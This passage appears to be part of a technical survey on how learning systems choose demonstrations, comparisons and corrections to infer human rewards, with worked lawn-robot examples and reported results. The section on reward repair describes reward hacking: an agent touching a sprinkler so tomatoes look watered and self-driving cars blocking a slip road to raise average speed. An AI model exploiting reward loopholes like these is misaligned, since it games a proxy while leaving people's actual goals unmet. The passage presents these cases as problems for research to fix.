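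The learner may also not know where its actions lead. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four paths to different objects. The person recommends the path to a carrot, perhaps because carrots are best or because the path to the treasure is too difficult. The learner has to explore the paths to find out. The paper's algorithm estimates how uncertain each reward is by combining uncertainty about the person's policy with uncertainty about the effects of actions. It then explores where that uncertainty could most affect its own policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for rewards of at most 1 and tasks of H steps, the learner needs at most about H⁵SA/ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, this matches the guarantee for a learner that can sample any state without travelling there. The method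 needs no prior over rewards, but it assumes that the person acts optimally.

### Choosing the environment

A learner that can change the environment can also rule out rewards that no amount of data from a single environment would exclude. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment where the learner expects even its best policy to do badly:

max over T of min over π of E[V*(T) − V^π(T)].

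Here T is an environment, V*(T) is the value of the best policy for a candidate reward, and V^π(T) is the value of policy π under the same reward. The average is over the learner's current beliefs. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected loss, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is highest.

On the lawn, each value of m is a different environment. If every θ from 0 to 16 is equally likely, then at m = 8 the robot loses 2 minutes on average whichever way it goes. At m = 4 it can lose only half a minute on average by going round, so it chooses to ask for a demonstration at m = 8 instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the score is zero in every environment, the policy that is optimal for the learner's average reward is optimal in all of them.

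They tested the method in the three-goal maze, which also contained lava. Each goal was worth 1 and each lava square −1. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that saw randomly generated mazes missed some of the goals, as did one that always saw the same maze.

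The results were more mixed in four simulated movement tasks. The learner chose from 20 variants of each task, with different walls, gravity or body shapes, and saw 50 demonstrations in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned reward in ten unseen variants. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen variants | Random variants | One variant |
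|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Seeing several variants helped in every task, though random variants helped only slightly in the maze. In two tasks, choosing the variants carefully worked better than choosing them at random. In Swimmer, a learner that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so learning the reward was unnecessary.

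### What an environment can reveal

Villin and colleagues were the first to prove how fast a learner improves when it chooses environments and sees noisy demonstrations. In each of n rounds, their learner picks an environment from a fixed list and sees m demonstrated routes. It then estimates a single reward that should work well even in its worst environment on the list.

They make strong assumptions about the person and the learner. The person maximises a reward that is linear in known features, plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and therefore chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q also counts future bonuses. For a single decision, this is the Boltzmann formula with η in place of β. The learner knows η and how every environment works.

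To compare environments, Villin and colleagues use curvature, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights. It measures how much the person's behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly. On the lawn, the curvature is

η · p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the person crosses. With η = 1 and θ = 11.5, it is 0.235 for a delivery where crossing would save 11 minutes, 0.028 for one that saves 8 and 0.0002 for one that saves 20. One demonstration at 11 minutes is therefore worth about eight at 8 minutes, or more than a thousand at 20, where the person nearly always crosses.

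With several unknowns, an environment can have high curvature in some directions and none in others. Suppose the shortcut in one garden crosses both the lawn and the flower bed. The person's choice then depends only on the sum of the penalties for crossing each. Raising the lawn's penalty by a minute and lowering the bed's by a minute would change nothing, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and no number of demonstrations in this garden can separate the two penalties. The directions the learner can learn about form the environment's identifiable subspace, which here is a single line. If the shortcut in a second garden crosses only the lawn, demonstrations from the two gardens together can identify both penalties.

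The curvatures of all the demonstrated environments add up to a matrix H, which records how much the learner has found out in each direction. If H(P) is the curvature of environment P, its information gain is

g(P) = the largest value of vᵀH(P)v / vᵀHv over all directions v.

The numerator is the information about v that one more round in P would provide, and the denominator is the information about v that the learner already has. A high ratio also means that the learner may do badly in P. If its weights are wrong by e, its loss in P is roughly ½eᵀH(P)e, so errors cause large losses in the same directions where the person's behaviour is informative. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in P is at most g(P) times a bound on the remaining estimation error. The learner can therefore reduce its largest possible loss by asking for a demonstration where g is highest.

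### A guarantee for any number of environments

The curvature depends on the person's true weights, which the learner does not know. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up in which the learner visits every environment on the list in turn. Once its estimate is good enough to predict the curvatures to within a constant factor, it switches to the environment with the largest estimated gain.

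Suppose the list has ten gardens. In nine, the shortcut crosses both the lawn and the bed, and in the tenth it crosses only the lawn. Assume every shortcut gives an equally strong signal. Let a be the total number of demonstrations in the first nine gardens and b the number in the tenth, so the gains are 1/a and 1/b. After 100 demonstrations, a learner that visits the gardens in turn will have a = 90 and b = 10, so the largest gain is still 1/10. A learner that always chooses the largest gain will have a = b = 50, so the largest gain is only 1/50.

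The general theorem has the same form. If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds, the learner's loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order

d* · d / (nm),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, which is two in the garden example, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that always takes turns, the same analysis gives a limit with the number of environments in place of d.

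The loss falls as 1/n because it depends on the square of the error in the weights, and that error falls as 1/√n. The learner can also ask for several routes each time it changes the environment. The theorem allows up to ηd*H² routes per round, where H is now the number of steps in a route.

If every environment on the list hides a direction, the learner cannot discover it by choosing among them. For example, if all ten gardens had a shortcut over both the lawn and the bed, the robot could still make mistakes in a garden where the shortcut crossed only the lawn, even after a million demonstrations. The theorem for unseen environments includes an extra term for this error, which does not shrink with n. If the person's behaviour fits slightly different weights, or the learner has η slightly wrong, the guarantee gains another permanent term, proportional to the person's shortfall. The theory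 does not cover a person who never acts randomly, because the learner relies on randomness in the person's behaviour to infer how strong each preference is.

The proof requires an extremely long warm-up. Villin and colleagues' experiments used one 100-step route per round. At those settings, even with a single unknown and a 5% chance of failure, their condition would require more than seven million rounds. They ran 100 rounds and set the warm-up to a third of that, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

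### Where each rule wastes demonstrations

| What the learner looks for | What it chooses | When it wastes a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the person's action probabilities (Lopes and colleagues) | A state | It already knows the best action, or a mistake would cost little |
| A large possible loss (Brown and colleagues) | A state | The loss comes from a decision later on the route |
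| Unpredictable actions (Kweon, Hwang and Park) | A starting point | Several actions are equally good |
| Information about the reward | A starting point | The answer would not change its policy |
| Information about which actions are good enough | A starting point | Its policy rarely visits the states concerned, unless it weights them by visits |
| A large expected loss (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | An environment | Another environment would reveal more, although less is at stake there |
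| High curvature compared with what it has already collected (Villin and colleagues) | An environment | During the warm-up, if many environments reveal the same thing |

A learner following any of these rules plans only one query ahead, so it may pass over a query that is of little use alone but would make the next one much more informative.

### How many demonstrations the choice saves

Villin and colleagues first tested their method on sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. When they differed from each other to a similar degree, the active learner visited them about equally often. Active learning helped most when some environments were much more distinctive than others. After 100 demonstrations from such a set, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments and multiplied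 it by 100.

| Method | Worst loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Copying the person in one environment | 20.0 |
| Learning the reward in one environment | 24.4 |

Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and up to three reachable goals. A learner that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The fivefold saving they report comes from this version, which omits the warm-up that the proof requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In the random environments, a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds increased the final loss by about 15%.

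The learner does need to see the person's demonstrations as it goes. Villin and colleagues also tried a version that chooses all the environments in advance, using curvatures calculated for a reward of zero. It was competitive in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than taking turns.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls blocked every goal, and the active learner often chose these. Villin and colleagues' simulated person moves at random when no goal is reachable, so the learner can infer that all the reachable squares are equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all". The inference works only if real people also move at random when they can't reach a goal. If someone stood still instead, as a real person might, the learner would wrongly conclude that they liked that square.

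## How does a learner choose which comparison to ask about?

Comparing two options is easier for a person than giving a demonstration, since someone who could not steer a robot arm can still say which of two movements looks better. But the learner has to generate both options, and it may learn nothing from the answer if it chooses the pair badly. Decision theorists and market researchers studied how to choose such questions before roboticists did, and they had different ideas about what a good question should achieve.

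### What a question is worth

In decision theory, preference elicitation usually serves one decision at a time, and a decision rarely depends on everything a person wants. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a method on this fact. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other people who faced the same decision. (A utility function scores outcomes, as a reward function scores states.) It then scores each possible question by its value of information:

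value of a question = expected value of the best decision after the answer − expected value of the best decision now.

Suppose the lawn robot has a single delivery to make, crossing would save 6 minutes, and every θ from 0 to 16 is equally likely. The average θ is 8, so without asking, the robot would go round. It could first ask whether the tracks are as bad as a 6-minute delay. The person says no with probability 6/16, in which case θ averages 3 and crossing leaves the person 3 minutes better off on average. The question is worth 3 × 6/16, or 1.125 minutes. Asking about 8 minutes, as the halving search would, is worth only 1 minute.

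The best threshold is 6 because the right decision changes there. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable threshold is always a point where two strategies tie, so the learner has few thresholds to check. Once the robot has its answer, it knows what to do on this delivery, although its range for θ is still 6 or 10 minutes wide. If answering would bother the person more than a delay of 1.125 minutes, the robot should not ask. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, makes the same point about any information whose benefit is smaller than the burden of getting it.

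Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on prenatal testing decisions, in which a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how she feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, and the data came from 51 women interviewed in an earlier study. The learner stopped asking questions when its expected loss fell below a threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, its recommendations fell short of the best choice by an average of 0.01 to 0.04, but the worst one fell short by 0.28. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the worst shortfall was 0.087.

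The questions were standard gambles. A halving search moves directly toward the person's point of indifference, where answers are least reliable. Chajewska and colleagues' learner often switched to another outcome before reaching that point, and its first question was on average 0.41 away from it on the same scale. Answers are more reliable farther from indifference; in the lawn example, a person with θ = 11.5 and β = 1 would answer the question about 6 minutes correctly 99.6% of the time.

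### Guarding against the worst case

A prior estimated from 51 people may not suit the next one. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without a prior and protect the person against the worst reward function that is still possible. Their learner chooses the policy that achieves the minimax regret,

min over π of max over r of [V*(r) − V^π(r)],

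where V*(r) is the best achievable value under reward r and V^π(r) is the value of policy π. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had used the same criterion to choose standard gambles.

If the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 16 and that crossing would save 10 minutes, going round could be up to 10 minutes worse for the person than crossing, and crossing up to 6 minutes worse than going round. A robot that has to commit to one route therefore crosses, because the largest possible loss is smaller. The more usual maximin rule is based only on the worst total each route could produce. Under that rule the robot would go round, since only crossing could leave the person worse off than before, by up to 6 minutes.

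Regan and Boutilier's learner asks bound queries: whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range. They compare two ways of choosing the state and action. One picks the pair whose reward has the widest range. The other, called "current solution", multiplies the width of each range by how often the action occurs in that state, either in the learner's policy or in the policy that would beat it by the most. Suppose the penalty for crossing the flower bed is between 20 and 60 minutes, the range for the lawn is 16 minutes wide, and no shortcut over the bed saves more than 15 minutes. Under the first rule, the learner asks about the bed, because its range is 40 minutes wide. Under the second, it asks about the lawn, because no sensible policy would cross the bed.

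In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the current-solution rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. The widest-range rule cut the total width to 15.6% of the original but reduced regret more slowly. In a simulated computing centre that shared resources between two servers, the current-solution rule brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. The simulated users never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

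### Questionnaires that adapt

In conjoint analysis, market researchers ask consumers to choose between products that differ in several features, and use the answers to estimate a weight for each feature. The researchers write the questions, so Besbes and colleagues contrast this method with their own problem, in which the learner does not choose the tasks it learns from.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe a method that picks each question based on the same person's earlier answers. Each choice adds linear inequalities on the weights, so the weights still possible form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The next question compares products that are about equally good under the current estimate and splits the polyhedron across its longest axis. Like the halving search, this method cannot recover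 from a wrong answer.

To fix this, Toubia and colleagues assume that each answer is correct with a fixed probability. They replace the single polyhedron with a weighted mixture of polyhedra, one for each subset of the answers, so some of the polyhedra are built without any given wrong answer. The number of subsets doubles with each question and reaches 1,024 after ten. In simulations with eight questions per person, the best version's error was 8% to 23% lower than the error with random questions. The advantage was smallest when people had similar tastes and answered erratically, and in that case a fixed questionnaire did about as well.

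They also ran a field test with 2,255 wine enthusiasts to help a manufacturer find out whether people would accept screw caps on expensive wine. Each participant answered two sets of ten questions, each set chosen by a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine, which most of them had a chance of winning. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

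| Where | Adaptive questions | Correlation | Non-adaptive questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Single polyhedron | 0.468 | Balanced fixed design | 0.430 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Mixture of polyhedra | 0.483 | Design tuned on a pretest | 0.449 |
| United States | Mixture of polyhedra | 0.300 | Design tuned on a pretest | 0.293 |

These gains are small and, across all participants in each comparison, not quite significant at the 5% level. The method of analysing the answers mattered more. Hierarchical Bayes, which uses other people's answers to stabilise each person's estimate, reached an average correlation of 0.411, compared with 0.350 for taking the centre of the polyhedron.

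### Demonstrations as answers

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats IRL as a form of preference elicitation. Each situation the person faces in the environment serves as a question and their action as the answer, so the learner only has to interpret the answers.

Their interpretation extends Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. They put priors on both the reward function and how reliably the person chooses good actions (β in the Boltzmann model), and infer both from the demonstration. The learner then plans for the inferred reward instead of copying the person. In 100 random problems and 100 random mazes, the resulting policies were consistently better than the demonstrator's, judged by the demonstrator's reward. The three older methods they tested did not improve on the demonstrator on average.

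Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis set active elicitation aside because they assume the learner has no influence over the person's environment. A learner that could choose the environment could again choose what to ask the person. It can get much of that control without changing the environment by showing the person recordings or simulations of two whole routes and asking which they prefer.

### Two routes and a noisy answer

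Comparing whole routes also avoids a weakness of bound queries. As Regan and Boutilier point out, people may confuse the reward of a state with the value of the states it leads to. A route includes its consequences, so the person can judge what happened.

With only two options, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that the person prefers route A to route B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

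where r(A) is the total reward of the route. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward is linear in features, then r(A) − r(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), where φ(A) now lists the route's total of each feature. The answer therefore carries information about the weights w only in the direction in which the two routes differ.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the pair of routes that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. Each candidate has a weight of its own in the learner's beliefs, and an answer multiplies it by the probability of that answer under the candidate. The volume removed is the total belief lost in this step, before the learner rescales its beliefs to sum to one. Like Amin and Singh's rule for choosing mazes, the score assumes the less informative answer:

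score = min over answers q of E[1 − P(q | w)].

In a simulated driving task, this learner needed fewer questions to find the reward than learners that did not choose their questions or did not generate new routes for them. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions and tested the method with people.

A flaw of this score is that it can be highest for a question whose answer teaches the learner nothing. For two options, the volumes that the two answers would remove always add up to 1, so the score can't exceed one half. It reaches one half whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely. Two identical routes therefore get the maximum score, because every candidate reward gives each answer a probability of one half.

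Suppose the lawn robot assigns equal probability to θ = 4 and θ = 12, and assumes β = 1. It can ask about two identical paths round the lawn or about crossing the lawn to save 9 minutes.

| | Two identical paths | Crossing to save 9 minutes, or going round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the second option if θ = 4 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Chance of the second option if θ = 12 | 50% | 95.3% |
| Robot's prediction | 50% | 48.0% |
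| Volume-removal score | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Person's own uncertainty, on average | 1.00 bit | 0.17 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.83 bits |

Volume removal chooses the query with two identical paths. Either answer halves the belief in both θ = 4 and θ = 12, which removes half of the volume but leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the robot had asked about the lawn and the person had chosen to go round, θ = 12 would have become 142 times as likely as θ = 4.

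Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, replace the score with the information gain in the last row:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

Active IRL uses this same quantity, the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own, to choose starting points for demonstrations. A good question is therefore one that the learner cannot predict but the person finds easy. If the person never errs and always has a strict preference, the person's uncertainty is zero and both scores rank two-option questions in the same order. Any difference in ranking comes entirely from the person's uncertainty, which volume removal counts as the learner's.

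The easier questions also help because people answer them more accurately. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two scores with simulated users in four tasks and with real people in three, including one with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen with each score. Using information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

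As with demonstrations, a learner that chooses questions by information gain can pick one whose answer would not change what the learner does. More recent work on robots has gone back to choosing comparisons by the expected value of information, as Chajewska and colleagues did.

### When the reward is a neural network

These methods suit a reward with only a few weights. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead trained a neural network as the reward model. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, the network learned to predict their choices with the logistic formula, and the agent learned to maximise the network's output. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train language models.

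Nobody can compute exact beliefs over the weights of a large network, so Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and asked about the pairs of clips on which their predictions disagreed most. This rule avoids pairs of identical clips, because every network predicts 50% for them and the disagreement is zero. But disagreement only roughly measures how much an answer would teach the learner, and in some of their tasks the rule did worse than choosing clips at random.

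*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes three studies from 2023 and 2024 that chose comparisons for language models using approximate uncertainty or optimism, and concludes that these methods "have yielded modest empirical benefit". Reducing the number of comparisons also matters less for a language model than for a robot that serves one person, because the company training the model can pool comparisons from many people and reuse them.

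Most of the clearer gains come from smaller simulated tasks. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) ask a crowd whether single actions were right or wrong. After each episode, their learner asks about the actions whose optimality is most uncertain, and it estimates each trainer's reliability as answers arrive. With simulated trainers, it learned faster in most of the tasks, which included three simple games and blood-glucose control. They call these results preliminary. They also describe DUO, another 2025 method, which chooses comparisons that are informative, varied and close to what the agent currently does. A learner that selects only for uncertainty may ask about behaviour that its policy no longer produces.

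### Repairing a reward that is almost right

A learner may need far fewer comparisons if it starts with a hand-written reward function. Such a reward is often mostly sensible but has a flaw that a good optimiser will exploit. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' examples, an agent has to water tomatoes, but visiting the sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the agent goes there and leaves some of them dry.

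Preference-Based Reward Repair keeps the original reward r̂ and learns a correction g to add to it. The method repeats four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward, r̂ + g.
2. Generate routes from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask the person to compare routes from the two policies.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons collected so far.

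The pairs are informative because training pushes the policy toward whatever the current reward overvalues. If the reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably exploit it, and the reference policy provides an example of behaviour that doesn't.

A learner cannot tell from a comparison alone which of the two routes has the wrong score. Suppose an engineer gives the lawn robot one point for each minute saved and forgets about the grass. The robot crosses the lawn to save 8 minutes, but the person prefers the reference route, which goes round. The learner could subtract more than 8 points from crossing or add more than 8 points to going round. If it added points to going round, the robot might start taking long detours on deliveries where the shortcut is paved.

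Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fit g with a loss that has three terms:

loss = L(r̂ + g) + λ₁ · average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ · average of g(preferred route)².

L is the usual penalty for mispredicting the person's choices. The λ₁ average covers the pairs that r̂ ranked correctly and discourages changes to their scores. The λ₂ average covers the pairs that r̂ ranked wrongly and discourages raising the score of the preferred route, so the learner mostly lowers the score of the other one. This assumes that hand-written rewards tend to score routes too high. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so enough evidence can outweigh the assumption.

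They tested the method in the tomato grid and in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars maximised it by blocking a slip road so that no other cars could join. After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired reward produced much better policies than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In traffic, it only matched a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that learned a reward from scratch. Another repair method took all its pairs from the policy it was currently training and chose them by how much several networks disagreed. It did worse, even with many comparisons. Giving it the three-term loss closed the gap only in traffic, so the choice of pairs mattered as well.

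The results are averages over only three runs, and all the answers were simulated from the true reward with the logistic model. A real person would have had to compare complete episodes, which lasted 5,760 steps in the insulin task. The theory is also weaker than the experiments. The regret bound, which grows as √T over T rounds, applies to an untested version that sometimes compares the two most informative policies instead. For the tested version, the paper proves that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This proof requires error-free answers for every possible pair of routes, based on how far each falls short of optimal behaviour, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

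### When each comparison takes two minutes

Choosing comparisons well matters most when the person has to experience each option. Someone adjusting a powered exoskeleton has to walk with each new setting before saying whether it is better than the last. The learner doesn't know in advance how a setting will affect that person's effort or comfort, so it may plan an informative comparison but pick settings that don't have the intended effects.

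In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the learner build two models at once. One predicts the physical outcomes of each setting for a given person, and the other predicts how much that person values those outcomes. The learner chooses the next setting using a rule called Boundary Lookahead.

1. Collect a set of target settings that the person might find about as good as the current one, and about which the learner still has something to find out.
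2. For each candidate setting, predict the outcomes it might have and the answers the person might give.
3. Update both models as if each of these had happened.
4. Try the candidate that would leave the least remaining uncertainty, on average, about comparisons with the target settings.

Information gain measures only how much the next answer would reveal about the reward, whereas Boundary Lookahead may choose a setting mainly because its outcome will help the learner design better comparisons later.

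Park and Collins tested the rule on 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. They counted how many comparisons the learner needed to predict 90% of new choices correctly, and assumed that each comparison would take two minutes.

| How the learner chose settings | Comparisons needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
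| By Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Even the best result required a lot of walking, much of it to compare pairs with nearly equal reward, which the test set deliberately included. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with a clear difference in reward, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 comparisons, or less than two hours.

Information gain needed more comparisons than random choice with the largest number of outcomes, and it was also worse at predicting the easiest choices. Park and Collins suggest that, with many outcomes, information gain leads the learner to remote regions where the candidate rewards disagree only because there is little data. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage in both cases. After 1,000 comparisons, the two active rules led to about equally good final settings, but Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins then restricted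 some of the controls and had the learner choose again without further comparisons.

No choice of comparisons can make up for a reward model that is too simple. Park and Collins's main model can represent curved and interacting preferences. When they replaced it with a model linear in the outcomes, the error levelled off above 10%, even though Boundary Lookahead still chose the settings. The lawn robot would have the same problem if the person counted the first crossing of the day as 11.5 minutes and later ones as only 2, because the tracks were already there. A robot that assumes the same θ for every crossing would be wrong about the first crossing or the later ones, whatever it asked.

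Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the person also raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only slightly. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any outcome that has a reasonable chance of mattering, even though this requires some extra comparisons.

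## What does an unrequested correction tell the learner?

A correction shows that the person prefers the changed behaviour to what the learner was doing. The changed behaviour may still not be the best available, because someone who pushes a robot away from the flowers may stop as soon as the flowers are safe. A learner that treats a correction as an optimal demonstration infers more from it, but some of those inferences may be wrong.

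Suppose the lawn robot has three routes. The quickest crosses the middle of the lawn. Cutting a corner takes 3 minutes longer and does 40% as much damage to the grass. Going round takes 7 minutes longer than crossing the middle and does no damage. If the damage from crossing the middle is as bad for the person as a delay of θ minutes, the three routes are as bad as delays of θ, 3 + 0.4θ and 7 minutes. With the true θ of 11.5, these are 11.5, 7.6 and 7 minutes.

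The robot estimates that θ is 4, so it heads for the middle. The person nudges it towards the corner and lets go. The person must prefer the corner to the middle, so 3 + 0.4θ is less than θ, which means θ is above 5. A robot that assumed the corner was the person's favourite route would also conclude that 3 + 0.4θ is less than 7, which would put θ below 10 and rule out the true value.

### Learning from small improvements

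Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) showed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* that a learner can approach the best behaviour even if it receives only improvements on its own suggestions. In each round of coactive learning, the learner offers an option and the person returns a somewhat better one, perhaps without meaning to teach anything. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Someone who rents a different film from the one recommended, or corrects a machine translation, gives the same kind of feedback.

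Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether clicks indicate improvements, using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved each student's clicked pages to the top of the list, then scored the original and reordered lists with relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked on nothing or only on the top result, so the list stayed the same. The clicks were just as reliable for students who saw results in reverse order or with the top two swapped.

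A guarantee also needs some measure of how large the improvements are. Let x̂ be the feature vector of the option the learner offers, x̄ that of the option the person returns, and x* that of the best option. As before, w* holds the person's true weights. Feedback is α-informative if

w* · (x̄ − x̂) ≥ α · w* · (x* − x̂) − ξ.

Here α is between 0 and 1, and ξ is zero or more and may differ from round to round. When ξ = 0, the condition is strict: the person always makes at least a fraction α of the possible improvement. The nudge towards the corner saved the person 3.9 minutes out of a possible 4.5, so it satisfies the strict condition for any α up to about 0.87. Any feedback satisfies the general condition if ξ is large enough, so ξ measures how far the person falls short of the strict one. A weaker version requires the condition to hold only on average over the person's possible responses.

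The learner's algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with w = 0, offers the best option under its current w, and after each response sets

new w = w + x̄ − x̂.

This is the gradient step from online inverse linear optimization, with the person's improvement in place of their best choice. The learner doesn't need to know α. It doesn't need to tune a step size either, because doubling every step would double w without changing the ranking of the options.

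The proof tracks the length of w and its dot product with w*. An update adds 2w · (x̄ − x̂) + |x̄ − x̂|² to the squared length of w. The first term is never positive, because x̂ was the best option under w. The second is at most 4R², where R is the greatest length of any option's feature vector. After T rounds, w is therefore no longer than 2R√T. Meanwhile, each update adds w* · (x̄ − x̂) to the dot product, which is exactly the improvement by the person's standards. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

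total improvement ≤ 2R|w*|√T.

If the person could keep making large improvements, w would have to grow longer than the updates allow. Since the improvement in each round is at least α times the regret, minus ξ,

average regret ≤ 2R|w*| / (α√T) + (sum of all ξ) / (αT).

If R and |w*| are both 1 and ξ is always 0, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 0.02 for α = 1 and 0.2 for α = 0.1. The learner with the weaker feedback needs a million rounds to reach a limit of 0.02. If ξ averages 0.01 per round, the second term stays at 0.01/α however long the learner continues.

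Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no learner can beat the 1/√T rate in general, using a problem in which every round depends on a new unknown weight. A learner can do better when the number of unknown weights is fixed at d, because the limit of 12.75√d from online inverse linear optimization also applies to the total improvement here. Dividing by α gives a limit on total regret of 12.75√d/α for strictly α-informative feedback, over any number of rounds. With 50 unknown weights and α = 0.1, that limit is about 900.

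In simulated web searches, feedback with α = 0.1 led to higher regret than feedback with α = 1, but by much less than a factor of ten. One reason is that responses chosen to meet the lower standard often exceeded it. Shivaswamy and Joachims then had the simulated users reorder pages by human relevance ratings, which no linear reward fits exactly. Average regret levelled off above zero, as the formula predicts. The perceptron still did better over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, an established method that they retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron took 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the support vector machine.

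### From one push to a whole trajectory

A robot arm usually gives way when pushed and then returns to its planned path, so a person who wants a different path has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats pushes as evidence about the reward. After each push, the robot updates its reward weights and replans the rest of the task.

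A push happens at one moment, but rewards depend on the whole trajectory. The robot therefore has to guess what trajectory the person had in mind. It uses the formula

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹U,

where ξ is now the planned trajectory and ξ′ the corrected one. U lists the person's force at every time step and is zero except at the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far a given force moves the path, and the matrix A sets how neighbouring points move together. As Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the result is the trajectory closest to the plan that keeps both ends fixed and moves the pushed point to its new position, with A defining what "closest" means. If A measured ordinary distance, only the pushed point would move and the path would have a spike in it.

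Suppose the arm carries a cup 30 cm above a table at five points between its start and its goal, and the person pushes the middle point down by 15 cm. If A penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring points, the five points move down by 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 cm. These shifts add up to 45 cm, three times the total if only the middle point had moved. Losey and colleagues used this version of A in their experiments, while the 2017 version was based on acceleration.

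### Deriving the update

Let Φ(ξ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person picks the corrected trajectory with probability

P(ξ′ | w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ′) − λ|ξ′ − ξ|²).

This is the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort, since a larger change takes more pushing. An exact probability would require a sum over every possible trajectory. The robot instead approximates the sum around its planned trajectory, which is its best guess at the optimum. This gives

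log P(ξ′ | w) ≈ w · (Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)) − λ|ξ′ − ξ|².

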